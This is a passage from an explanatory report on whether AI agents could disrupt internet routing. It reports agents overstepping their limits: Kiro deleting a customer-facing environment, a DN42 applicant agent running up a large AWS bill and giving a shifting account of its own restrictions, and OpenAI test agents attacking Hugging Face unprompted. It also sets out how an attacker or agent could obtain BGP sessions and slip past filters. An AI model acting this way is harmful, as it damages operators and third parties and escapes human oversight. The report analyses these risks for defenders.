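An accident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows what can happen when an agent has write access to a live system. The Decoder summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

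Amazon blamed user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and said that any developer tool or a person could have caused the same problem. The company said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson said that region was in mainland China, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

The two accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change, and excessive permissions would explain how it was able to. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the system, but an engineer might have hesitated before deleting something customers were using. Permissions that are safe enough for a cautious person may therefore be too broad for an agent. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access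 to production systems.

Several employees told the Financial Times about a second incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

In March, Amazon disputed another report, about outages on its shopping site, but acknowledged that in one outage an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The tool did not need write access to contribute to the outage, because a person carried out its advice. An operator that limits its agents to reading and recommending is therefore still somewhat exposed to their mistakes.

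Neither incident was a BGP failure, and neither account mentions a change to routes. Constantini writes in *Bad Actors Could Trick AI Into Deleting the Internet. Policymakers Should Act* that AWS went down for roughly 13 hours, and warns that losing AWS could take down a third of the internet. But Amazon says the December incident interrupted one billing tool in one region.

### Language models that look for hijacks

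Monitoring services already raise alarms about suspicious routes, but many of these alarms are false. Two groups have tried to improve detection with language models, and a third has used them to explain incidents that another system detected.

*From Topology to Behavioral Semantics* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes BGPShield, which starts with a written description of every AS, including its owner, country, size and neighbours. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that networks with similar roles get similar lists. When the path to a prefix changes, BGPShield compares the networks on the old and new paths. The difference is large if, for example, a small company appears where a large carrier used to be. BGPShield raises an alert if the difference is unusual compared with those from the previous hour.

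The researchers tested BGPShield on 16 incidents from 2008 to 2025, with about 24 hours of routing data for each. Its full version detected all 16. BEAM, an older detector that learns each network's role from its business relationships, detected 12. The four it missed included the 2022 hijack of Celer Bridge, which had also passed origin validation.

On average, fewer than 5% of BGPShield's alerts were false, but the researchers counted an unconfirmed alert as correct if it matched any of five suspicious patterns, including one for mistakes in an organisation's own ROAs. For the day around the YouTube hijack, the version with the largest model produced 641 alerts that were counted as correct and 28 that were counted as false. An operator could ignore alerts about other people's addresses, but a team watching the whole internet would have had to find the hijack among all 669.

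BGPShield can add a network it has not seen before in 0.6 seconds on average, whereas BEAM needs about 65 hours of retraining. These are the times needed to update each system, not the times either would take to warn of a hijack.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security*, used a much larger set of incidents than earlier studies, which had used at most 18 real ones. They had language models search 13 operators' mailing lists for reports of hijacks and leaks, and two experts confirmed 232 of the 244 candidates. BEAM's accuracy on this set was only 58%, although its developers had reported that it found all 18 incidents in theirs.

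General-purpose models did no better. Given only abnormal messages, GPT-5 judged 39% of the incidents correctly, and DeepSeek-R1, the best model, judged 56% correctly. The researchers then built RouteLLM by training a small Llama model on routing data. Before it judges a message, the system looks up evidence from before the incident, such as which networks used to announce the prefix and whether a ROA covered it.

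The final test added 17 older incidents, for a total of 249. The researchers trained RouteLLM on 170 and tested it on the other 79, repeating this with five random splits. Its accuracy averaged 87% for whole incidents and 95% for individual messages. It missed 12% of incidents and had false-positive rates of 7% for incidents and 2.15% for messages.

A router that receives 2.3 updates a second, the typical rate in the BGP Vortex study, gets about 199,000 a day. At a false-positive rate of 2.15%, RouteLLM would wrongly flag more than 4,000 of them. RouteLLM also takes up to about a second to process each message, so one copy could not keep up with that router. An operator could avoid both problems by using a faster detector first and sending only the suspicious messages to RouteLLM.

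The paper also reports that about 90% of the messages RouteLLM flagged were abnormal, which looks too high. The test data had about 1,000 normal messages for every abnormal one. At that ratio, a false-positive rate of 2.15% would produce more than 20 false alarms for each real one, so only about 4% of flagged messages would be abnormal. The method used to average the scores may explain the difference, but an operator would need to resolve this before relying on the system.

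The incidents are also ones that operators noticed and discussed in public, so the data may underrepresent quiet hijacks, such as those of unused addresses in April 2026.

*BEAR* (Li, Fedeli and colleagues, 2025), a paper with co-authors at Amazon, presents a system of the same name that analyzes incidents after another system has detected them. BEAR collects the paths to the affected prefix from before and after the incident began and prompts a language model to describe what changed. The model then classifies the incident as a hijack or a leak and writes a report. BEAR repeats the analysis five times and keeps the most common answer.

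Experts judged all 54 of BEAR's reports correct when it used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 80% correct when it used Llama 3.3. Only ten of the 54 incidents were real. Another ten were copies with altered AS numbers and dates, and the other 34 were invented with help from a language model. The evaluation could not measure how often BEAR raises false alarms, because every case it received was already known to be a hijack or a leak.

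Li and colleagues report how many tokens BEAR uses, but not how long it takes. The model has to read about 154,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, to produce a report. A 2023 leak at Angola Cables involved 697 prefixes and produced too much data for the model to read at once, so the researchers split the data into 576 parts and summarised the results in four rounds. The final report was accurate but took a lot of computation. Large-scale disruption would probably create even more data, when operators would need an answer quickly.

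None of the three papers reports operational use. BGPShield and RouteLLM ran on recorded data, and Li and colleagues describe connecting BEAR to an operator's other systems as future work.

Faster detection would also shorten only part of a disruption. Softaculous knew about its hijack but still had to ask Hetzner repeatedly for help, and Telegram's reports to Rcom went unanswered while the false routes remained. A detector allowed to block routes could act without waiting for anyone, but each false alarm might cut off a genuine destination. For example, a rule against unusual countries would have cut off HSBC's website.

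### Catching a bad change, whoever makes it

Suppose the university from the earlier example, AS 64499, gives an agent write access to its border router and asks it to restore access to a partner's website. The agent wrongly blames the outgoing filter on the session with the second carrier, AS 64500, and removes the filter. Meanwhile the partner fixes its own server, so the change appears to have worked. But the router now offers AS 64500 all the routes it learned from the first carrier, which is the leak described earlier.

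Configuration verification could catch this before the change reaches the router. A program such as Batfish would calculate the effect of the new settings and compare it with the university's requirements. It would find the problem only if those requirements included a rule that routes from one carrier must never go to the other. If the only requirement were that users must be able to reach the internet, the change would pass. The ETH Zurich researchers derived their requirements from a correct version of each network, which an operator with a long-neglected configuration does not have. They also warn that such programs model real networks incompletely and sometimes inaccurately.

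Limited permissions would keep the agent from applying its own change. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) lists this separation first among its requirements for operators, along with automatic checks, controlled deployment with a way to recover, and a record linking each request to its outcome. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) applies the same idea to mobile radio networks. Its model can request more information and propose an action, but only a separate system can change the configuration, after an operator approves. For the university, this would help if the engineer examined the change rather than just accepting the agent's explanation.

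A staged rollout with automatic rollback would limit the damage if the monitoring covered measures such as the number of routes offered to AS 64500, which would jump within seconds. A check on whether the university's users could get online would pass at first, because they would notice nothing until the link filled up.

If all of these fail, AS 64500 can still refuse the leaked routes with its own filter, which does not depend on the university's agent, staff or software. The filter would not help if the agent withdrew the university's own prefixes, since neighbours accept withdrawals, but the university would then be the main victim.

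If many operators used the same agent, it would matter more that their neighbours filter routes independently. An engineer's mistake usually starts in one network, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause the same wrong change in many networks at once, for example after an update to a common make of router. The benchmarks test one network at a time, so they cannot show how likely this is. A second copy of the same model might approve the mistake, but a filter that another company's engineers built from registry records would still reject the routes.

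## The AI agent that tried to join the DN42 network in 2026

An AI agent without access to an existing network's routers could try to start its own network, but at least one other network would have to agree to a BGP session with it. In May 2026, an agent asked to join DN42, a network that volunteers run for practice, but never established a session. The public internet is harder to join, although a person willing to help could get an agent past most of the obstacles.

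### A practice version of the internet

DN42, short for Decentralized Network 42, lets people run real BGP without affecting public routing. Members connect their routers through tunnels, which are private links that carry packets across the ordinary internet. According to its home page, DN42 has more than 1,500 ASes and 1,700 prefixes. That is about 2% of the number of ASes on the public internet and less than 0.2% of the number of IPv4 routes. DN42 has no central authority, and the speaker in the conference talk *Automating BGP peerings in the DN42 environment* knew of nobody who was paid to work on it.

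DN42 members use addresses and AS numbers reserved for private networks. Public networks should refuse routes to those addresses, so a hijack inside DN42 would normally stay there. dn42's *Policies* also discourage public services that give direct access to DN42 from the internet. The separation is incomplete, because some members also use their public AS number in DN42. dn42's joining guide, *Getting Started*, tells them to keep their DN42 routes separate from their public routes to prevent leaks.

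A newcomer starts by copying the registry, a public collection of text files, and adding files that describe themselves, their AS number and their addresses. They submit the additions as a pull request, a proposed change that the registry's maintainers review. They have to sign the change with a cryptographic key but may use a nickname. They then look for peers by chat or email, set up a tunnel to each one and start a routing program.

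One willing peer is enough, because most members carry traffic for all their peers. For the same reason, the usual rule against passing one peer's routes to another does not limit how far a false route can spread in DN42. Members rely more on origin validation, and most reject announcements that no ROA covers.

### The request of 9 May

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of the incident. On 9 May, JertLinc3522 posted a request in the registry's issue tracker, introducing itself as a friendly AI agent whose user, JertLinc, wanted it to join DN42 and index the network. It said its instructions prevented it from writing code in such repositories, and asked an administrator to create the registry files for it. JertLinc had set a deadline of the following week, when the agent's key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire.

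The volunteers told the agent to read the joining guide and closed the request. It replied that it could not write code there without explicit permission from its user, a weaker restriction than it had first described. Someone told it to ask for permission, and it later submitted a pull request.

Volunteers were more worried about the index. One pointed out that people could already consult the registry and copies of the routing table, so an agent trying to join would probably look for individual machines. It would do this with a port scan, which sends connection attempts to many addresses to see which services answer. DN42's members often tolerate such scans. According to Lan Tian's account, whoever runs one customarily announces it on the mailing list first, lets others opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate.

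InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent planned a much faster scan, at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. The agent rented five AWS machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, along with load balancers and other services. It then applied its deployment template repeatedly, and each time AWS created another copy of the whole installation.

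The plan was badly suited to the task, because the extra machines weren't needed to scan DN42's IPv4 addresses and couldn't have made a full IPv6 scan feasible. DN42's main IPv4 range contains 262,144 addresses, so a cheap server sending 1,000 probes a second could try one port on every address in under five minutes. Its IPv6 range contains 2^120 addresses. Even at 20 gigabits per second, or about 30 million of the smallest packets each second, trying them all would take more than 10^21 years. Members of DN42 estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

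If the agent had found a peer and started the scan, it could have accidentally done real damage. Many members run their routers on small rented servers, and the scan's 20 gigabits per second would have overwhelmed the first one to carry the traffic. The volume of traffic would have caused this harm even if the agent had announced no false routes.

### The volunteers' response and the bill

Some volunteers treated the agent as entertainment. They tried to make it waste outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for. They also discussed with it how long an IPv6 scan would take and asked for a way to opt out. Others tried tarpits, websites that keep an automated visitor busy with endless worthless pages. The agent appeared in DN42's chat channel and built a website with notes on how the people there behaved.

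The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours. By then AWS had charged $6,531.30 to the operator's card, and InfoQ reports that the operator found out from this charge. AWS's budget limits rely on cost data that can be up to a day old, so a limit may take effect only after the money is spent. AWS records machine rentals within minutes, and an alert on those records would have warned the operator much sooner. The operator could also have blocked the account from renting large machines.

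AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, according to the operator, who concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". The volunteers banned the agent and, according to InfoQ, adopted a rule that only real people may take part. That rule will be hard to enforce, because the joining guide, as last edited on 1 August, doesn't mention it and still allows nicknames and anonymous contact details. A person could also submit an agent's work under their own name, and a reviewer would see an ordinary set of files.

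### How much the episode can prove

About two months earlier, another agent had got further. It asked to join DN42 on its operator's instructions and submitted a correct pull request to register its network. The network never appeared in DN42's global routing table, and Lan Tian infers that it never connected to other members. The agent may have failed to find a peer or set up its router, or its operator may have lost interest.

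So by March 2026 an agent could handle the registration, at least when a person was involved. In May, one volunteer also complained of a recent surge in registrations by language models. People noticed the agents that announced themselves or behaved oddly, so an agent that joined competently and kept quiet may have gone undetected. We therefore can't use the two known failures to estimate how often agents succeed.

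They also don't measure what current models can do. Nobody has established which model JertLinc used or what instructions it had, beyond what it told the volunteers. A stronger model might have read the guide, noticed the size of the address range and rented one small server. Judging by the NetConfArena results, the strongest models can probably set up a tunnel and a BGP session.

It is not certain that the request came from an agent. One volunteer thought that it didn't read as if an agent had written it and that the talk of deadlines suggested a scam, though he could not see what anyone would gain. The later behaviour, such as creating the same cloud installation repeatedly, looks more like an agent running unattended than a person pretending to be one. The claims about the bill and its reduction come only from the operator, who also asked for donations and so had a reason to exaggerate.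 Lan Tian edited the chat logs for readability and filed the post under "Fun", and "Bankrupted" in its title is probably a joke.

Whatever the agent was, it showed no sign of trying to disrupt routes. Its goal was to scan machines, and it openly asked for help and gave its user's name. An agent trying to cause an outage would have had good reason to avoid all of this. The episode is better evidence about what an agent can get access to on its own. With a cloud key, this one could rent 240 processors without asking anyone, but it needed another person's cooperation to get a BGP session.

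### Becoming a network on the public internet

A newcomer to the public internet also needs an AS number, addresses and a neighbour, but has to deal with organisations that ask for contracts and proof of identity.

AS numbers come from five regional registries. An applicant can become a member of a registry or, in some regions, apply through an existing member that acts as a sponsor. The registry or sponsor normally asks for company records or, where it accepts individuals, an identity document. The applicant also signs a contract and explains why the network needs its own number, usually because it will connect to more than one other network. Applicants don't have to be telecom companies, and hobbyists in Europe regularly get numbers through sponsors.

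IPv4 addresses are harder to get. The registries have few unused ones left, so most newcomers buy or lease a block from an existing holder. They need at least a /24, because other networks generally ignore anything smaller. DN42's default allocation, a /27 with 32 addresses, would be too small to use on the public internet. IPv6 addresses are plentiful, and a newcomer can often get them through the same sponsor as the AS number.

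The address holder then adds an entry to a routing registry and preferably signs a ROA. If the newcomer has leased the block, its owner may have to do this or sign a letter of authorisation.

Finally, the newcomer needs a provider. A traditional transit contract involves a sales process and a physical connection in a data centre. Some hosting companies offer BGP sessions more cheaply on rented virtual servers. A careful provider checks that the customer holds the AS number and is allowed to use the addresses, then sets up the session with a filter that accepts only routes for those addresses.

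An agent could do much of this work, but not all of it:

| Step | What an agent could do alone | What needs a person or company |
|---|---|---|
| AS number | Choose a sponsor, describe the planned network and complete the forms | Supplying identity documents and signing the contract |
| Addresses | Find a block and negotiate by email | The holder's agreement to sell or lease, and a buyer who can sign |
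| Route records | Prepare registry entries and ROAs | Access to the holder's registry account |
| Provider | Compare offers, place an order and pay with a card it has been given | The provider's decision to accept the customer and enable BGP |
| Connection | Configure the router, announce the prefix and correct mistakes | The provider's choice of what its filter accepts |

Providers and registries partly automate how they handle applications, so a person may never look closely at one. A person or company must still be responsible for the network, because an AI system cannot legally enter into a contract.

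### Operators who remove the obstacle

A single complicit operator, who could be the agent's user, could supply everything in the right-hand column that the applicant has to provide. The operator would sign the contracts with a genuine identity or an existing company, then give the agent the passwords and a payment card. The identity checks would give investigators someone to look for afterwards, but they would not reveal that an agent was going to run the network. An operator who already runs an AS could skip the application and give the agent the login to a working router.

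A careless operator could do the same without meaning any harm. JertLinc apparently gave an agent full access to a cloud account to save effort. A small company that gave an agent similar control of its border router would also give it a BGP session that the company's provider already trusts, and the provider would see no change in the customer or the connection.

A careless provider removes a different obstacle, as in the impersonation case that APNIC described. That deception depended mainly on correspondence, which a language model can write well. An agent that tried the same thing might still need to forge documents or answer a phone call, and a provider that checked with the real holder through an independent contact address would refuse the request. Breaking into a network that is already connected would avoid the application process.

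An agent with a legitimate BGP session would still have little power over other people's traffic if its provider strictly filtered the routes it announced. The application process gives the agent no sure way to find a provider with looser filters.

Such a filter would not stop the malformed messages described earlier, so an agent that had its own small network and knew of a suitable router flaw would not need to impersonate anyone or find a careless provider. If the provider closed the session to end the attack, the agent's user would need another provider, which might ask the first one why it had disconnected the customer.

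## AI-assisted intrusion and what it could reach in a network

An attacker who breaks into a network that already has BGP sessions does not have to apply for an AS number or persuade a provider to connect them. If AI makes break-ins easier, it may also make the access requirement easier to meet. The evidence from 2026 comes from attacks on real organisations and from tests on simulated networks.

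### Six hundred firewalls in 55 countries

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls which connections can pass between a company's internal network and the internet. In AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon security chief CJ Moses describes the attacker as one person or a small group with low to medium technical skill, probably motivated by money.

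The attacker searched the internet for firewall management pages, where administrators change the settings, and tried common passwords. This worked without a flaw in the firewalls because their owners had left the pages open to the internet, with a weak or reused password and no second proof of identity.

The attacker used at least two commercial language models across every later stage, one mainly to write tools and plan attacks, and another for advice on moving further into a particular victim's network. The plans included step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's internal network, along with working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining machines. The models also wrote scripts that extracted passwords from stolen firewall settings. Much of the code was clumsy and failed in unusual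 cases, but Moses thinks an operation of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

At several organisations, the attacker took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that holds the accounts and passwords of a company's Windows network. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as attackers often do before demanding a ransom.

The simple methods failed against targets that had installed their security updates or closed the ports the attacker needed. The attacker wrote in their notes that one victim's main systems were "well-protected". When an attack failed, the attacker could not work out why or improvise another, and moved on to an easier victim.

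AWS knows this because the attacker left plans, notes and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker using the same methods might have gone unnoticed, so the campaign is better evidence of what an unskilled attacker can do with AI than of how many have done it.

### From a company's firewall to a carrier's router

Most companies do not have an AS number. A typical office firewall has a single outbound route, which sends all traffic to the internet provider. An intruder who controls the firewall can cut off the office, watch its traffic or use the device to get into the office network, but cannot announce routes because the firewall has no BGP session.

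A carrier's border router may have BGP sessions with hundreds of other networks, and it passes on routes it learns from them. Carriers usually accept logins to these routers only from a separate management network, and they log the commands. The routers run different software from office computers, and their operators are often on duty day and night.

FortiGate firewalls can also run BGP, and some companies with their own AS use one as their border router, so the distinction is not absolute. An intruder on such a firewall would control a trusted BGP session, but the provider would still accept only the announcements its filter allowed. AWS does not say how many of the 600 devices had such sessions, and it reports no changes to routes.

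An attacker can also use a compromised firewall to reach more valuable equipment. The firewall's stored settings include administrators' passwords, a map of the routes inside the company and details of encrypted links to other sites. Some of the devices appeared to belong to managed service providers, companies that run networks for many customers, so one set of stolen passwords could give access to all of those customers' equipment.

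If the victim were a carrier, the intruder would still have to get from its office network to its routers. If the routers check logins against the same Active Directory as the office computers, a stolen copy of that directory might be enough to log in as an engineer. The copy would be much less useful if the routers used separate accounts and required a hardware key.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

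The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

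AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the newest results, on a much harder range that AISI spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive research. Its designers deliberately planted no attack route. They included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic protection on individual machines. The models had to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research network's chief administrator account, with no advice on how to do it.

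| Range | Model | Published | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
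| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The five-hour figure in the title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, comes from the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The models' methods matter more for the FortiGate comparison than the time they took. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, all skills the FortiGate attacker lacked. In February, an organisation with good basic security could expect an AI-assisted amateur to go elsewhere. After November's tests, that expectation looks much less reliable, at least against someone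 who can use the strongest models without their safeguards.

Few people can do so at present, because safeguards that AISI had switched off normally stop these models from helping with attacks. But Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027, since they have trailed the leading models by four to six months.

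### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. AISI had also turned off some Windows password protections because they worked badly on simulated machines.

A fault in the range made the test easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into internet-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. AISI described this starting position as "assumed compromise", as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the models get into a network from outside.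 AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is fair in one respect, since a larger budget, better tools or a human adviser could all improve a model's performance. But an alert security team could turn some of the successes into failures, so the results are not a safe minimum for networks that have one. Haigh says the results are no evidence that a model could evade such a team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security quotes him as saying that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies by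 themselves.

None of the three ranges simulates a carrier, so the models did not have to find a border router, log in to it or get another network to accept a route. The strongest models could probably configure a router once they had a login. The open questions are whether an agent could get from a carrier's office network to its routers before anyone noticed, and how neighbouring networks would handle its route announcements. A range with several simulated carriers, working filters and engineers who respond to alarms could help answer both.

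### Hundreds of agents against one company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company; they were trying to solve a test for which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards against hacking.

*AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that investigated the attack. About 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages on a message board in one week. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and agents picked up tasks from one another. Hugging Face took days to detect the intrusion, and OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible.

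Agents can therefore coordinate in large numbers against a real company, even without a person directing them. But these agents all had the same developer, and they were stealing data, which an intruder can do quietly. Diverting traffic on a large scale would cause complaints within minutes.

In *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, a commentary from the same month, Komaitis (2026) argues that the internet's openness helps agents like these, because public documentation, name records and software repositories let a machine work out how systems fit together. He does not discuss BGP, but it fits his description well, because route collectors and registries publish which networks connect to one another and which addresses have no ROA. Providers' filters are private, however, so an agent could learn much about how networks connect and still not know which BGP sessions would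 accept a false route.

No public evidence shows an AI agent altering routes on the public internet without permission. Tuquero mentions no routing changes in the Hugging Face incident, and the agent that tried to join DN42 never established a session. Meta's work with Confucius suggests that network operators may already use AI systems to change routes.

The absence of a known case is only weak reassurance. Collectors record route announcements, which don't show whether a person, a script or an AI agent entered the command. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers behind the Softaculous hijack or the campaign against Chinese carriers, and they could have used AI without leaving any sign in the routing data. AI-assisted attacks in general are also becoming more common. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says the NCSC received more reports of them in November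 2026 than in the previous six months combined, although part of the increase may come from victims looking harder for AI.

### The case that cheap expertise changes the risk

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had the broad and sustained effects that governments and theorists expected. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI to change all three to different degrees, but mainly to relieve the shortage of experts. He thinks this will make cyberattacks considerably more useful as strategic weapons.

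"Broad and sustained" is close to what reach and persistence mean for a routing attack, so his argument applies here if the need for expert labour is what has prevented such an attack. The AISI results suggest that this labour could become cheap. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts at networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000, which many criminal groups could afford. A real campaign would cost more, because the attacker would also have to find a way in and avoid defenders.

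Software can also work on many targets at once. AISI completed all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, too short a time to do them one after another at those speeds. A human team would need twelve times as many experts to do the same.

Low-cost AI agents are most useful to intruders where weaknesses are ordinary and numerous. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports, citing the NCSC's annual review, that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through flaws in internet-facing software, phishing, misuse of genuine accounts, or remote-access services. An agent can search for all of these continuously, and small internet providers have them too.

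An AI agent could also help an attacker react faster than defenders. Engineers took many hours to end the Softaculous and Telegram hijacks, whereas an agent watching public route collectors could respond to a repair within minutes.

Of the other obstacles Sulmeyer describes, secrecy rules don't bind criminals or uncontrolled agents, but prediction remains difficult for everybody because networks choose routes according to private policies. An agent could simulate the public part of the routing system many times, but it would have to guess those policies.

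Whether an attacker would cause an outage also depends on motive. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. The FortiGate attacker was apparently preparing to demand ransoms, and a regional outage would have stopped victims from paying. A government at war, or an AI agent with a badly chosen goal, might not have that reason to avoid an outage.

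### What labour does not buy

An intruder gains only the trust that neighbours place in the compromised network. Suppose an agent takes over the border router of the company in the earlier examples, whose provider accepts only its /16. More work on that router, however skilled, will not get another prefix past the provider's filter, because the filter runs on the provider's equipment.

The agent could instead break into the provider, or alter the registry entries from which the provider builds its filter. With a stolen registry account, as at Orange España, an attacker could make other networks reject the victim's genuine routes without using a BGP session. More work by the agent can therefore weaken the filter indirectly, but each additional account belongs to another organisation with its own passwords and staff.

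The attacker who gained access to 600 FortiGate firewalls succeeded by choosing the easiest victims from a very large number and abandoning the rest. Only a few dozen carriers have enough customers and peers to spread a false route across much of the world, so an attacker who needs access to one of them cannot keep moving on to easier targets.

The Zero Energy results are most worrying here. If a model can reliably defeat a hardened network, carriers are less protected by having few easy targets. They would then have to rely on noticing an intruder in time, which no published AISI range has tested. Models have also helped people find flaws in router software, and a suitable flaw might let an attacker disrupt a carrier without logging in.

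Carriers can also use AI models to look for weaknesses in their own networks. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. A carrier could have a model check every customer session for a missing filter or a loose prefix limit. The carrier can read its own settings, which gives it an advantage over an outsider who has to guess them. But these checks only help if the carrier acts on what the model finds, and the NCSC's review suggests that many organisations have left familiar weaknesses unfixed for years.

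Repair also limits an attacker, because once the provider closes the BGP session, an agent can no longer re-announce a false route, however quickly it acts.

### Many compromised networks acting together

The argument for greater risk is strongest when an attacker controls many networks at once. Most known routing attacks have come from a single network. But one AI-assisted attacker has now gained access to hundreds of organisations, and hundreds of AI agents have divided work among themselves. Nobody has combined these two capabilities to attack routing.

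An attacker who compromised many networks would be more likely to have a false route accepted by at least one provider. Suppose one provider in twenty fails to filter its customers' route announcements; the true share is unknown. An attacker with one compromised network would have a 5% chance of being connected to such a provider. If the attacker had 600, each with its own AS and BGP session, about 30 would be connected to such providers, and the attacker would not have to know in advance which ones.

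Many simultaneous leaks would also take longer to repair. If 30 leaks like Allegheny's in June 2019 began together, engineers at many companies would have to identify the faulty sessions while handling complaints from their own customers, and some of the engineers would have trouble reaching one another. It seems plausible that the leaks would disrupt several regions for some hours.

However, the example overstates the attacker's access, because the owners of most hacked firewalls have no BGP session to misuse. Even if 600 networks withdrew all their own routes, less than 1% of ASes would go offline, and most of those carry no traffic for other networks.

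Some defences do not weaken when more networks are used in an attack. A router that performs origin validation rejects an invalid route whether one network or 600 announce it. The attacker could still announce unsigned addresses, forge the origin of a route or leak genuine routes. Many small networks buy transit from the same carriers, so an engineer at one carrier could apply a stricter filter to all its customers in a single change, although a rushed change could also cause an outage.

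Intrusions are harder to keep secret when there are more victims. The attacker would have to keep access to all the networks until the chosen moment, while any of them might change a password, install an update or discover the intrusion. AWS uncovered the whole FortiGate campaign through one badly secured server, and its warnings helped organisations in several countries respond.

An attacker who controlled several large carriers would be more dangerous than one who controlled hundreds of small companies. Each carrier could spread false routes to thousands of networks, and neighbouring operators would hesitate to disconnect it. If several carriers failed on the same day, other networks would also have fewer places to send their traffic, so the total loss could exceed the sum of the losses from each failure alone.

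Even then, the agents would depend on the network they were disrupting. The largest models run in data centres, and an agent there reaches a distant router over the internet. If the attack cut that connection, the agent could no longer monitor or respond to what engineers were doing. It could leave instructions on the routers, but these would not adapt as the engineers removed them. An attacker could avoid this by leaving some paths intact, but those paths would then stay intact for other people as well.

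## Assessments of a deliberate global shutdown, 2010 to 2025

Long before AI agents existed, engineers debated whether anyone could deliberately shut down the internet. In 2010, Jim Cowie considered whether a hostile state could do it. In 2025, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, asked whether a government could do it to stop a dangerous AI. Neither was writing about an AI attacker, but much of what they wrote about carriers, filters and repair applies regardless of who is attacking.

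### Cowie's "cybernuke"

About two weeks after the China Telecom leak of April 2010, an article in Forbes asked whether China might be testing a "cybernuke". Cowie, a co-founder of the internet monitoring company Renesys, replied in CircleID's *How To Build A Cybernuke* (2010). He used the word for an attack that shuts down or takes over a large part of the internet rather than one organisation. He considered three methods: hijacking everything, cutting cables, and sending a message that crashes routers.

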